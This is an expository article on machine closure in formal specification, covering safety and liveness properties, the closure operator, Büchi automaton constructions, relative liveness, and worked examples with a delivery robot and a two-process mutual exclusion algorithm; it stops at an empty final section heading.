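# Machine closure: when a liveness requirement restricts finite behaviour

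## Safety, liveness and the condition that links them

Machine closure is a condition on formal specifications of systems that run step by step, such as computer programs, communication protocols and robots. A formal specification defines mathematically which sequences of events are correct. Engineers often split it into a safety part, which defines the steps the system may take, and a liveness part, which defines what must eventually happen. The two parts are machine closed when a system that has satisfied the safety part so far can always continue in a way that satisfies both. When they are not, the liveness part also rules out steps that the safety part appears to permit.

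To find out whether a system may take a certain step, a reader of its specification looks at the part that lists the steps. Without machine closure, that part can allow a step that the safety and liveness requirements together rule out. Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, a note for users of his specification language TLA+, gives this as the reason such specifications are hard to understand. The text never states the prohibition, and each requirement may look harmless on its own.

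### Behaviours and properties

The theory describes a run of a system as a behaviour, which is an infinite sequence of states. A state is an assignment of values to variables. A prefix, or finite behaviour, is a finite initial piece of a behaviour. If a system stops, its run can still be treated as infinite by repeating the last state forever. Any infinite sequence of states counts as a behaviour, whether or not the system at hand could produce it.

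A property is the set of behaviours that satisfy some requirement. The property "x is never negative" is the set of all infinite sequences in which no state gives x a negative value. Joining two requirements with "and" (∧) gives the set of behaviours that satisfy both.

In this example, a delivery robot's state is its location, which can be a dock, a hall, a lab or a basement. From the dock it can move only to the hall. From the hall it can go to the lab, go to the basement, or wait. From the lab it can only return to the hall. Once in the basement, it stays there forever. Let S be the property "start at the dock and use only these moves", and let L be "eventually reach the lab". A designer who writes S ∧ L wants the robot to follow these moves and eventually deliver something to the lab.

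### Safety and liveness

Informally, a safety property says that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property says that some good thing eventually does. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) turned the informal description of liveness into a definition and restated the one for safety. They require the bad thing to be irremediable, so a property P is a safety property if every behaviour that violates P has a prefix after which no continuation can satisfy P. Their examples include mutual exclusion (two processes never execute their critical sections at the same time) and partial correctness (a program never stops with a wrong answer). In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) states the condition in terms of satisfying the property: a behaviour satisfies a safety property exactly when every non-empty finite prefix of it does. The robot's S is a safety property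 because any behaviour that violates it has a wrong starting place or a first illegal move.

Lamport's wording depends on what it means for a prefix to satisfy S, and he has defined this in two ways. In the book, a prefix satisfies a property if the behaviour that repeats its last state forever does so. This definition suits systems that may halt at any point, but not the robot, which has no dock-to-dock move. The one-state prefix "dock" would violate S before the robot had done anything. The definition in *Fairness and Hyperfairness* (Lamport, 2000) fits the robot better, because it says that a finite sequence satisfies a property if it is the prefix of some infinite behaviour that satisfies it. Every place on the map has at least one onward move, so every finite route that starts at the dock and keeps to the map satisfies S. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety is also the right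 one here, because Lamport's book considers only properties that still hold when a state is repeated, and S is not one of them.

No finite observation can refute a liveness property. Formally, P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α, there is an infinite sequence β such that α followed by β satisfies P. Termination is an example, and so is the guarantee that every request is eventually served. A request that has waited a week does not violate this guarantee, because it may still be served later.

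The robot's L passes this test because appending "lab, lab, lab, …" to any finite sequence of places gives a behaviour that satisfies L. This works even for "dock, hall, basement". The robot cannot move directly from the basement to the lab, but the definition of liveness allows β to be any sequence of states, whether or not the resulting behaviour satisfies S.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses a topology in which two behaviours are close if they share a long prefix. In this topology, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, which contain behaviours arbitrarily close to any given behaviour.

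If a system has at least two states, a and b, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The proof uses the requirements "from some point on, always a" and "from some point on, always b". Each is a liveness property, but no behaviour satisfies both. Gordon Plotkin, who had proposed the topological characterisation, was unhappy with the definition of liveness for this reason. Combining two liveness requirements may therefore produce a property that is not a liveness property, and adding a liveness requirement to a safety property carries a similar risk.

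### Four temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact language for writing properties of behaviours. In the table, p and q stand for statements about a single state, such as "the robot is in the lab", and ¬ means "not".

| Formula | Reading | A behaviour satisfies it when | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p is true in every state | safety |
| F p | eventually p | p is true in at least one state | liveness, if p is possible at all |
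| p U q | p until q | q is true in some state, and p in every state before it | in general neither |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q holds, or p is true forever | safety |

The robot's L is F lab. The formula ¬basement W lab means that the robot does not enter the basement before it has been in the lab, and it also holds if the robot never goes to either. Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a mixed property. In the table's notation, p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q, the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

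Lamport writes □ for G and ◇ for F. The letter U is more likely to cause confusion because it has two meanings. Alpern and Schneider use it as in the table, so p U q requires q to become true eventually. In Lamport's book, p U q also holds if q never becomes true and p stays true forever, which is the meaning of the operator W. A reader who applies the wrong convention will add or lose the requirement that q eventually becomes true.

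### The closure of a property

In his book, Lamport writes C(P) for the strongest safety property that P implies, which captures what P requires of finite behaviour. A behaviour satisfies C(P) if each of its finite prefixes is a prefix of some behaviour that satisfies P. In his example, P is the property that x starts at 0, increases by 1 at a time, and eventually stops. C(P) also allows behaviours in which x increases forever, because x could still stop after any finite prefix.

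On the robot's map, inspection is enough to find C(S ∧ L), though larger specifications need a method. Behaviours that keep to the map and visit the lab belong to it, since they satisfy S ∧ L already. One further behaviour belongs to it as well: dock, then hall forever. That robot never delivers anything, but at every moment it still could. A robot that enters the basement before it has seen the lab has a prefix that nothing in S ∧ L begins with, so its behaviour falls outside. The closure is therefore

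C(S ∧ L) = S ∧ (¬basement W lab).

### Machine closure

A pair (S, L), where S is a safety property, is machine closed if every finite behaviour that satisfies S has a continuation with which it satisfies S ∧ L. Theorem 4.5 of Lamport's book gives an equivalent condition:

C(S ∧ L) = S.

In words, the whole specification restricts finite behaviour exactly as much as S does. The book states the theorem for a liveness property L. The 2000 paper does not require L to be a liveness property, which is convenient because several liveness properties taken together may not form a liveness property.

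To prove the equivalence, first suppose that every finite behaviour that satisfies S has a continuation in S ∧ L, and take any behaviour in S. Each of its prefixes satisfies S, so each is a prefix of some behaviour in S ∧ L. By the definition of C, the behaviour is therefore in C(S ∧ L), so S lies inside C(S ∧ L). The opposite inclusion holds for any safety property S and any L, because S ∧ L implies S and C(S ∧ L) is the strongest safety property that S ∧ L implies. For the converse, suppose that C(S ∧ L) = S. A finite behaviour that satisfies S is then a prefix of some behaviour in C(S ∧ L), and so, by the definition of C, a prefix of some behaviour in S ∧ L.

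The robot's specification is not machine closed, because the prefix "dock, hall, basement" satisfies S but has no continuation that both keeps to the map and reaches the lab. The same failure is visible in the formulas, since C(S ∧ L) contains the clause ¬basement W lab and S does not. A hidden prohibition is a prefix that S allows but that cannot be extended to a behaviour satisfying both S and L. Someone who reads only the map will conclude that the robot may go from the hall to the basement at any time, but the full specification allows this only after a visit to the lab. The map could not express this restriction on timing by omitting the arrow from the hall to the basement, because the behaviour "dock, hall, lab, hall, basement, basement, …" is correct.

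L can rule out a finite behaviour that S allows, even though a liveness property by definition excludes no finite behaviour, because liveness and machine closure require different kinds of continuation. For L to be a liveness property, "dock, hall, basement" needs a continuation that reaches the lab, and any sequence of states will do. For machine closure, the continuation must also keep to the map. Every continuation that reaches the lab has to leave the basement, which violates S. In topological terms, L is dense in the space of all behaviours, but that does not make it dense within the smaller closed set S. Similarly, the irrational numbers are dense in the real line but include no integers.

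L removes from S the behaviour in which the robot goes from the dock to the hall and stays there forever. Liveness requirements ordinarily exclude endless delay of this kind, where no particular step causes the violation. L also removes every behaviour in which the robot spends some number of steps in the hall and then stays in the basement forever. In these behaviours, the step into the basement causes the violation, even though S permits it.

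A liveness requirement can also restrict finite behaviour in a purely numerical specification. In Lamport's 2019 note, a variable x starts at 1, and each step that changes x multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The liveness part requires x to be odd infinitely often. Taken alone, this excludes no finite sequence, since one can always append odd numbers. But once x is multiplied by 2, 4 or 6, it stays even under every later multiplication, so the liveness part leaves only 3, 5 and 7 as permitted multipliers. Lamport's mailing-list post *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure* gives a smaller example, in which x starts at 1 or 2 and doubles at each step, while the liveness part requires x to eventually equal 17. No behaviour satisfies both parts, so even the initial states are forbidden.

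A more realistic case in Lamport's book is an algorithm for two processes that share a resource. Each process raises a flag when it wants the resource, waits until the other's flag is down, uses the resource, and lowers its own flag. If both raise their flags before either has looked at the other's, both wait forever. To ensure progress, a designer might require that whenever a process is able to take a step, it eventually takes one. Suppose process 1 has raised its flag and is about to check process 0's flag, which is still down. Process 1 can take a step, so it must eventually do so. If process 0 now raises its flag, process 1 can never move again and the requirement fails. The combined specification therefore rules out deadlock only by forbidding process 0 to raise its flag at that moment, although the program text allows it.

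Lamport also explains why the progress requirement is still a liveness property on its own. One can extend the deadlocked prefix with a complete new run of the algorithm in which both processes keep moving. The resulting sequence satisfies the requirement, but it is not a run of the program, because the program has no step that leads from the deadlocked state to the start of the new run.

A 2020 blog post, *Machine Closure*, applies this to an agent on a rectangular grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must eventually reach the top right, moving only up or to the right and avoiding a forbidden region near the top. Some of its paths lead into a pocket beside that region, from which no permitted move leads out. An agent that checks each move against the rules but doesn't know the layout ahead cannot tell that it is heading into the pocket. It would need foresight, but the safety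 part does not state this requirement. The delivery robot has the same problem if it consults only its list of moves.

### One set of behaviours, several splits

Machine closure depends on how a requirement is divided into two parts. Let P be the set of behaviours that satisfy the robot's S ∧ L, and let S′ be S ∧ (¬basement W lab), which adds to the map the rule that the robot must not enter the basement before visiting the lab. The pair (S′, L) also describes P, because every behaviour in P already obeys that rule. This pair is machine closed because every finite route that satisfies S′ can be extended to a behaviour in P. Such a route has either visited the lab, in which case any further moves on the map will do, or ends in the dock or the hall, at most two moves from the lab.

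P can be divided in other ways that are not machine closed. For example, one could add to S the rule that the third place on the route is not the basement. This excludes the prefix "dock, hall, basement" but still allows "dock, hall, hall, basement", which also cannot be extended to a route that satisfies P. A longer rule could forbid a robot that has not yet been in the lab from entering the basement during the first ten states, or the first thousand, but the resulting division would still not be machine closed.

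By Theorem 4.5, if S ∧ L describes P, the pair is machine closed only when S equals C(P), so a given set of behaviours has exactly one suitable safety part. Lamport observes in the 2000 paper that L, however, can be replaced by any property that gives the same conjunction with S, from S ∧ L at the strongest to "not S, or L" at the weakest, without affecting machine closure. Rewriting L therefore cannot make a pair machine closed unless it also changes which behaviours are correct.

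Making the pair machine-closed is not enough if the change also alters the set of correct behaviours. Removing the move from hall to basement from the map makes the pair machine-closed, but it rules out a previously correct behaviour in which the robot delivers to the lab and then goes to the basement.

A suitable split always exists. Alpern and Schneider's proof constructs one by taking C(P) as the safety part and, as the liveness part, every behaviour except those that are in C(P) but not in P. For the robot, the only excluded behaviour is dock and then hall forever, so the liveness part is "do anything except go to the hall and wait there forever". Combined with S′, this odd requirement has the same effect as "eventually reach the lab".

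### Where the names come from

The condition has had several names, and the earliest came out of work on fairness, the assumption that a system which chooses repeatedly between alternatives does not neglect any of them forever. *Appraising fairness in languages for distributed programming* (Apt, Francez and Katz, 1988) examines which definitions of fairness make sense for a given programming language. Apt and colleagues presented a first version at a conference in 1987. One of the paper's criteria is that a scheduler, the component that picks the next action, must be able to satisfy the definition. The paper gives the example of a program that repeatedly adds 1 to x by either of two alternatives, one always available and the other available only when x is divisible by 3. If fairness means that the program must choose both equally often, no run is fair.

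It is still not enough for a program to have some fair run, because a scheduler chooses each step without information about how the run will develop and might reach a point from which no fair run is possible. Apt and colleagues call this "painting itself into a corner". They therefore call a notion of fairness "feasible" if, for every program, every finite initial segment of a run extends to a fair run.

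The term "machine closed" comes from *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988), which studies how to prove that a detailed specification correctly implements a more abstract one. In that paper, a specification consists of a state machine, which generates the permitted steps, and a supplementary property, which normally expresses liveness. It is machine closed if the supplementary property adds no safety property to those the state machine already imposes. The term applies to a single specification, whereas feasibility is a condition that a notion of fairness must meet for every program in a language.

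Two years later Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber described the same relation as L being a liveness property "with respect to" S, a phrase close to the later idea of relative liveness. They wanted specification writers to avoid specifications without it, but Abadi, Alpern and colleagues disagreed in *Preserving Liveness* (1991). Lamport's 2000 paper proposed machine closure as the definition of fairness, so that L is a fairness property for S exactly when the pair (S, L) is machine closed. It also took the image of a scheduler painting itself into a corner and applied it to specifications, where the automaton that generates the steps must never do so.

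## Working out what a goal forbids

The rule missing from the robot's map is easy to find by inspection, because the map has four places and one trap. For larger specifications the closure gives a procedure. Write the conjunction S ∧ L, compute C(S ∧ L), and compare the result with S. If the two are equal, L forbids no finite behaviour that S allows. If they differ, take any behaviour that is in S but not in C(S ∧ L). It has a shortest prefix that no behaviour in S ∧ L begins with, and the last step of that prefix (or the initial state, if the prefix has only one state) is where the behaviour went wrong. What remains is to describe all these steps by a rule R, itself a safety property, such that

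S ∧ R = C(S ∧ L).

Usually several rules satisfy this equation. C(S ∧ L) is one, but it repeats everything in S, and the shortest addition to S is more useful to a reader. For the robot, that addition is ¬basement W lab.

We have to conjoin the requirements before taking the closure. One of the closure laws listed in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) is that the closure of "A or B" is the closure of A or the closure of B. The corresponding law for "and" does not hold. The earlier pair of requirements, "from some point on, always a" and "from some point on, always b", is a counterexample, because the closure of each is the set of all behaviours but the closure of their conjunction is empty. Likewise, a reviewer who examines S and L separately will find nothing wrong with either.

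A short argument in Lamport's book shows that the closure captures every consequence L has for finite behaviour. Let G be any safety property that F implies, and take a behaviour in C(F). Each of its prefixes begins some behaviour in F, which is also in G, so each prefix satisfies G. Since G is a safety property, the whole behaviour satisfies G. Any prohibition that follows from F therefore also follows from C(F).

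### Why a machine-closed split always exists

Alpern and Schneider's decomposition splits a property F into C(F) and the liveness part

L′ = F ∨ ¬C(F),

so a behaviour satisfies L′ if it satisfies F or if it has already broken the safety part. The conjunction gives back F because every behaviour in F is in C(F), and a behaviour in C(F) can satisfy L′ only by being in F.

It is less obvious that L′ is a liveness property, which means that every finite sequence of states α has a continuation that satisfies L′. If α begins some behaviour in F, that behaviour satisfies L′. If it begins none, no behaviour starting with α is in C(F), because α would be a prefix without a continuation in F. Every continuation of α then satisfies ¬C(F), and so satisfies L′.

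By Lamport's Theorem 4.5 the split is also machine closed, because its safety part, C(F), is exactly the closure of the conjunction, F.

L′ is often an awkward formula, and a designer who started from S and L does not need it. The original L can stay. Every behaviour in S ∧ L satisfies both C(S ∧ L) and L, and every behaviour that satisfies C(S ∧ L) and L satisfies S and L, because C(S ∧ L) implies S. Hence

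C(S ∧ L) ∧ L = S ∧ L.

The pair (C(S ∧ L), L) is machine closed and describes the same correct behaviours as before. The only difference is that R has been added to the safety part.

### Computing the closure with an automaton

When the specification has finitely many states, a program can compute the closure. The usual tool is a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider published the construction in 1987, in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*. It has two steps:

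1. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts nothing.
2. Make every remaining state accepting.

The first step removes the states from which progress is no longer possible. The second drops the requirement to make progress, so a run only has to stay among the remaining states, which is what the closure requires.

Manolios and Trefler describe the first step as removing the states that cannot reach an accepting state. Taken literally, this can leave in too many states, because a run has to visit accepting states infinitely often. If the robot's lab opened only onto the basement, the lab could be an accepting state for the goal "visit the lab infinitely often", but the automaton would accept nothing from there. The states to remove are those with no path to an accepting state that lies on a cycle.

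The new automaton accepts exactly the sequences in the closure. If it accepts a sequence, then after any prefix its run is in a state from which the original automaton accepts something, so the prefix has a continuation that the original accepts. Conversely, if every prefix of a sequence has such a continuation, then each prefix has a run that stays within the remaining states. Because there are only finitely many states, König's lemma implies that the whole sequence has an infinite run within them.

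There is also an automaton for the liveness part, L′ = F ∨ ¬C(F). It accepts everything that the original automaton accepts and everything that the closure automaton rejects.

### The robot with two goals

For the goal "eventually reach the lab", the automaton must track the robot's location and whether it has visited the lab. This gives six reachable states: the dock, hall and basement before any visit to the lab, and the lab, hall and basement afterwards, since the robot never returns to the dock. The three states after a visit are accepting because the goal has already been met.

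The automaton accepts nothing from the state "basement, no visit yet" and something from each of the other five, so the first step deletes only that state. This also removes the transition into the basement from "hall, no visit yet" but keeps the one from "hall, after a visit". The hidden rule is therefore "no basement before the first visit to the lab", or ¬basement W lab.

Whether the robot may go down to the basement depends on where it has been. The automaton therefore has two basement states where the map has one, and deleting arrows from the map could not have expressed the rule. Lamport discusses a similar property, "x must equal 1 before it can equal 2", which TLA, the temporal logic underlying TLA+, cannot express in terms of x alone. He adds a Boolean variable that records whether x has been 1. The robot's designer can also add a variable, *seen*, which starts false and becomes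 true when the robot enters the lab. The map then permits the move from hall to basement only if *seen* is true. Lamport proves that an added variable is enough for any safety property that a mathematical formula can describe, so a rule that depends on history can always go into the list of permitted steps. He considers the theorem of little practical significance because its proof starts from a description of the property and constructs the program from it.

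Now change the goal to "visit the lab infinitely often", written G F lab. One visit no longer settles anything, so the automaton needs no memory beyond the robot's place. It has four states, of which only the lab is accepting. The basement cannot lead back to the lab and has to go. The dock, the hall and the lab all remain, because from each of them the robot can shuttle between hall and lab forever. The closure is

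C(S ∧ G F lab) = S ∧ G ¬basement,

and the hidden rule is "never basement". Deleting the arrow from hall to basement, which would have been a mistake under the first goal, is now the right repair, because a route that delivers to the lab and then goes down was never correct under this goal.

A reader who knows that the robot must visit the lab again and again may well see that the basement is off limits. The rule for a single visit is easier to miss, because the robot may enter the basement, but only after it has visited the lab.

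Neither closure excludes the route that goes from the dock to the hall and waits there forever. For the first goal, this is the only behaviour that L still has to exclude. For the second, L excludes every route that eventually stays in the hall forever, however many deliveries came before. This ban on endless waiting is the part of the goal that concerns liveness, and it is what remains once the restrictions on finite behaviour have moved to the safety part.

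### How a progress requirement hides a deadlock

In a program with several processes, the forbidden step may look entirely innocent. Lamport gives the name UM, for "unacceptable mutual exclusion", to the two-process algorithm in which each process raises a flag before it uses a shared resource. The processes have the numbers 0 and 1. Process p has a flag x[p], initially false, and a program counter pc(p), which gives the label of its next statement. It repeats the following loop:

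- *ncs*: do work that does not involve the resource (the noncritical section).
- *wait*: set x[p] to true.
- *w2*: continue only when the other process's flag is false.
- *cs*: use the resource (the critical section).
- *exit*: set x[p] to false.

UM keeps the two processes from using the resource at the same time. If both were in their critical sections, the one that entered last would have passed *w2* while the other's flag was up, which *w2* does not allow. The problem is the order of events shown below.

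| Event | pc(0) | x[0] | pc(1) | x[1] | Able to step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ncs | false | ncs | false | both |
| Process 0 leaves its noncritical section | wait | false | ncs | false | both |
| Process 1 leaves its noncritical section | wait | false | wait | false | both |
| Process 1 raises its flag | wait | false | w2 | true | both |
| Process 0 raises its flag | w2 | true | w2 | true | neither |

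The last row is the deadlock, and the program text allows every step on the way there.

Let UMSafe be the safety property that the program text describes. Let UMLive be the progress requirement, from the earlier account of this algorithm, that whenever a process can take a step, it eventually takes one.

The hidden prohibition applies to the step from the fourth row to the fifth. In the fourth row, process 0 is at the statement *wait*, and nothing in that statement prevents it from running, but no behaviour that takes this step satisfies both UMSafe and UMLive.

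Lamport generalises this into an invariant, a statement that is true in every state of every behaviour satisfying UMSafe ∧ UMLive. It is formula (4.7) in his book:

¬(pc(0) = pc(1) = w2).

The invariant is true at the start, when both processes are at *ncs*. Only a process p executing *wait* while the other process is at *w2* could make it false. But a process at *wait* always has its flag down, so the other process can take a step at that moment, and UMLive requires that it eventually does. The step by p would make that impossible, so p never takes it, and the invariant stays true.

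The invariant also turns out to be the whole of the hidden rule. Suppose the program has reached a state in which at most one process is at *w2*. If the other process is in its critical section or about to lower its flag, let it finish, after which the one at *w2* can go ahead. If the other is at *ncs* or *wait*, its flag is already down and the one at *w2* can go ahead at once. If neither is at *w2*, let one process run until it needs the other to lower its flag, and proceed as before. A scheduler that goes on in this way and gives the processes alternate turns at the resource lets both step infinitely often, which satisfies UMLive. So

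C(UMSafe ∧ UMLive) = UMSafe ∧ G ¬(pc(0) = pc(1) = w2).

For a programmer, the rule means that a process must not raise its flag while the other is at *w2*. To obey it, a process would have to check the other's position and raise its own flag in one indivisible step, but the statement *wait* only sets a flag. UMSafe ∧ UMLive therefore has no deadlock, while code that follows the program text can still deadlock. Lamport replaces UMLive with weak fairness, a weaker requirement under which a process must step only if it remains able to. The deadlock then shows up as a fault of the algorithm.

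### When the goal leaves nothing

The procedure also covers goals that cannot be met. In the example from Leslie Lamport's mailing-list post, x starts at 1 or 2 and keeps doubling but must eventually equal 17, so S ∧ L is empty. Since no prefix begins a behaviour in an empty set, C(S ∧ L) is empty too, and the rule to add to S is "false".

With the same S, what L forbids depends on the target value. If the goal is that x eventually equals 16, L forbids no finite behaviour, because x can reach 16 from either starting value. L excludes only behaviours in which x stops changing before it reaches 16, which S permits because TLA+ formulas of this kind always allow a variable to stay unchanged. If the goal is that x eventually equals 1, L rules out the starting value 2, so the hidden rule is "start at 1". If the target is 17, L rules out both starting values.

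Even an impossible goal F has a machine-closed split. If no behaviour satisfies F, its safety part C(F) is empty and its liveness part L′ = F ∨ ¬C(F) is true of every behaviour. The pair is machine-closed because no finite behaviour satisfies C(F), so there is none that lacks a continuation. Comparing C(S ∧ L) with S is therefore not enough, and a second check is needed that C(S ∧ L) is not empty. Without that check, a designer who replaced S with the closure in the doubling program would get a machine-closed specification that no behaviour satisfies.

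### Goals that give a number

Many goals do not divide behaviours into correct and incorrect ones but assign each of them a value, such as a response time or a rate of power consumption. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, extend the closure to such goals. Their quantitative property is a function Φ that gives every infinite sequence w a value from an ordered set. Its safety closure is

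SafetyCl(Φ)(w) = inf sup Φ(uw′),

where the infimum is over all finite prefixes u of w, and the supremum is over all infinite continuations w′. In words, after each prefix one takes the best value that is still attainable (or, if no continuation attains it, the least upper bound of the attainable values). This bound can only fall or stay the same as the prefix grows, and the closure is the level it falls to. If the only values are 0 for false and 1 for true, the definition gives back C.

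The familiar results also hold for quantitative properties. The closure is the lowest safety property that is never lower than Φ. A quantitative property is safe if every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" is refuted by some finite prefix. The decomposition uses the minimum in place of "and", so every Φ is the minimum of SafetyCl(Φ) and some liveness property Ψ. One such Ψ equals Φ wherever the closure is strictly higher than Φ, and takes the highest possible value everywhere else.

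In the robot example, suppose the lab has weight 2, the hall 1 and the basement 0, and let the value of a route be the highest weight it meets infinitely often. Routes that leave the map get 0. A robot that returns to the lab forever scores 2, one that ends up waiting in the hall scores 1, and one that enters the basement scores 0. The best attainable value is 2 until the robot enters the basement, and 0 afterwards. The closure is therefore 2 for the route that waits in the hall forever, although the route's actual value is 1, and Ψ has to account for the difference. The values thus contain a hidden penalty for entering the basement, which becomes a prohibition if a value of 2 is required.

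Boker and colleagues give an example with requests, grants and clock ticks. Let Φ be the average response time if no response ever takes more than n ticks, and 0 otherwise. Higher values rank higher here, even though a user would prefer a low average. The closure is n for every sequence that stays within the limit, because however fast the responses have been so far, a run of slow ones can bring the long-run average up to n. Once a response exceeds the limit, the closure is 0. The safety part therefore checks the limit, and the liveness part tracks the average, which here adds no restriction of its own to finite behaviour.

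For automata whose transitions carry numerical weights, the construction resembles deleting hopeless states. One computes the highest value attainable from each state, which takes polynomial time for the common ways of combining weights. Boker and colleagues apply it to a device that can fail, where the value is the maximum long-run power consumption. The closure captures the limit a failure puts on later consumption, while the liveness part gives the consumption as if the device never failed.

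Discounted sums, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives, are already safe, so the closure leaves them unchanged. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each visit to the lab, and each step of delay halves what a visit is worth. Each step the robot waits in the hall immediately halves the best total it can still earn, whereas no finite wait does any harm under "eventually reach the lab". As the wait continues, that best total tends to 0, which is exactly what the robot earns by waiting forever, so no separate liveness part remains.

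## Relative liveness: judging a goal against the behaviours a system has

Adding a hidden rule to the safety part repairs a specification, but it does not change a robot already at work. The reviewer of an existing system has to judge whether a goal suits a fixed set of behaviours. The ordinary definition of liveness is of little help because it allows continuations the system cannot produce, so even a robot in the basement counts as able to reach the lab. The reviewer needs to know whether one of the system's own continuations meets the goal.

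In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) defined safety and liveness relative to a given condition, such as the progress of time. Under that condition, a response deadline has many characteristics of a safety property. In *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions*, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper use a system's behaviours as the condition and base a verification method on this relative definition.

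### Safety and liveness within a system

Let B be the set of behaviours a system has, and let P be a goal.

- P is a relative liveness property of B if every prefix of a behaviour in B has a continuation that stays in B and satisfies P.
- P is a relative safety property of B if every behaviour in B that violates P has a prefix after which no continuation within B satisfies P.

These are the ordinary definitions, restricted to prefixes and continuations that the system can produce. If B contains every infinite sequence of states, they are the same as Alpern and Schneider's definitions.

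For any smaller B, a property can be a liveness property without being a relative liveness property, or the reverse. "Eventually reach the lab" is a liveness property but not a relative liveness property of the robot's map, because the robot cannot reach the lab after the prefix "dock, hall, basement". The requirement "never go directly from the dock to the lab" is not a liveness property, since no continuation of "dock, lab" satisfies it. But it is a relative liveness property of the map, which has no such move.

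Relative safety also depends on the system. The table shows the results for "eventually reach the lab" in four versions of the robot, which differ in whether the robot may wait in the hall and whether it may enter the basement before first visiting the lab.

| Waiting in the hall | Basement before the lab | Relative safety property? | Relative liveness property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| allowed | allowed | no | no |
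| forbidden | allowed | yes | no |
| allowed | forbidden | no | yes |
| forbidden | forbidden | yes | yes |

If the robot may enter the basement early but may not wait, it can miss the lab only by going straight down from the hall, and after that step it can no longer reach the lab. The goal is then a safety property for this system, although it is a liveness property by the ordinary definition. If the robot may wait, it can stay in the hall forever, and every prefix of that route still allows a later delivery.

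Only the robot in the last row reaches the lab on every route. Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's Theorem 4.8 generalises this: every behaviour in B satisfies P exactly when P is both a relative safety property and a relative liveness property of B. If every behaviour in B satisfies P, relative safety holds because there are no violations, and relative liveness holds because every prefix already has a continuation in B that satisfies P. Conversely, suppose P has both properties but some behaviour in B violates it. By relative safety, that behaviour has a prefix with no continuation in B that satisfies P. This contradicts relative liveness, which guarantees such a continuation for every prefix.

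When B contains all sequences, the theorem reduces to Alpern and Schneider's observation that the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one every sequence satisfies.

A system that fails to satisfy its goal therefore has at least one of two faults. If relative liveness fails, some step puts the goal out of reach. If relative safety fails, the system can postpone the goal forever while the goal remains attainable. The original robot has both faults. A fairness assumption can rule out the endless postponement, but the first fault needs a different remedy because the robot cannot leave the basement once it is there.

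### Comparing prefixes

Write pre(B) for the set of all finite prefixes of behaviours in B, and B ∩ P for the behaviours in B that satisfy P. Lemma 4.4 of Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper turns relative liveness into an equation. P is a relative liveness property of B exactly when

pre(B) = pre(B ∩ P).

The proof has three steps:

1. Every behaviour in B ∩ P is also in B, so pre(B ∩ P) is always contained in pre(B).
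2. Suppose P is a relative liveness property of B, and take any prefix w in pre(B). By definition, w has a continuation that stays in B and satisfies P. The complete behaviour lies in B ∩ P, so w is in pre(B ∩ P). Together with step 1, this makes the two sets equal.
3. Suppose the two sets are equal, and again take any w in pre(B). Then w begins some behaviour in B ∩ P, and the rest of that behaviour is the continuation that the definition requires.

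If a prefix is in pre(B) but not in pre(B ∩ P), the goal P implicitly forbids it. For finite-state systems, a program can compare the two sets using memory polynomial in the size of the automata, though *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) reports that goals written as LTL formulas require more.

If B is a safety property S, the equation is the condition for the pair (S, P) to be machine closed. For a general B, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper state that the pair (B, B ∩ P) is machine closed exactly when P is a relative liveness property of B. For example, B may be the behaviours of a robot that never waits forever, and the reviewer then tests the goal with that fairness assumption already in place.

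Machine closure and relative liveness differ mainly in use. Machine closure applies to a pair of formulas. If the pair is not machine closed, its author can move the missing rule into the safety part without changing which behaviours are correct. Relative liveness applies to a goal and a system whose behaviours are given. If the goal is not a relative liveness property of the system, someone has to change the system or the goal, because rewriting the specification is not enough.

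In topological terms, P is a relative liveness property when the behaviours that satisfy it are dense in B. This means that every finite prefix of a behaviour in B can be extended to a behaviour in B that satisfies P.

Unlike ordinary satisfaction, relative liveness can be lost when a system loses behaviours. If the lab door jams, the robot that may wait in the hall but may not enter the basement early can only go to the hall and wait there forever. It could already do this before the door jammed, but "eventually reach the lab" is no longer a relative liveness property because no remaining behaviour reaches the lab. A reviewer therefore has to repeat the test after removing behaviours from a system, as well as after adding them.

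### Satisfaction within fairness

Proofs that a program eventually does something almost always need a fairness assumption, and there are many kinds to choose from. To avoid depending on this choice, Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper say that a system satisfies a property P "within fairness" if P is a relative liveness property of the system's behaviours.

Their example is a server that manages a resource. A client sends a request, and the server replies with a result if the resource is free or a rejection if it is locked. The goal is that the server sends a result infinitely often. In the correct version, the server can unlock the resource again. This version does not satisfy the goal outright, because it can lock the resource once and then reject every later request. But after any finite behaviour it can unlock the resource and answer the next request with a result, so it satisfies the goal within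 fairness.

In a faulty version, nothing can unlock the resource. After the action *lock*, the server rejects every request, and no fairness assumption can change this. The goal is therefore not a relative liveness property of this server, and it implicitly forbids locking the resource.

A system that satisfies an ordinary safety property within fairness satisfies it in every behaviour. If a behaviour violated the property, it would have a prefix that no continuation could repair, including any continuation the system allows.

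No fairness assumption that is feasible in the sense of Apt, Francez and Katz can guarantee a goal that fails this test. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) gives the argument for goals of reaching some set of states. If that set is not reachable from every reachable state, the system can follow a finite path to a state from which the goal cannot be reached, and a feasible assumption cannot exclude a finite path. The paper uses "full fairness" for the assumption that every goal reachable from all reachable states will be met. For the robot, the states must include the variable *seen*. Otherwise a robot that goes down to the basement after its delivery would count as unable to reach its goal.

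### An implementation that meets the goal

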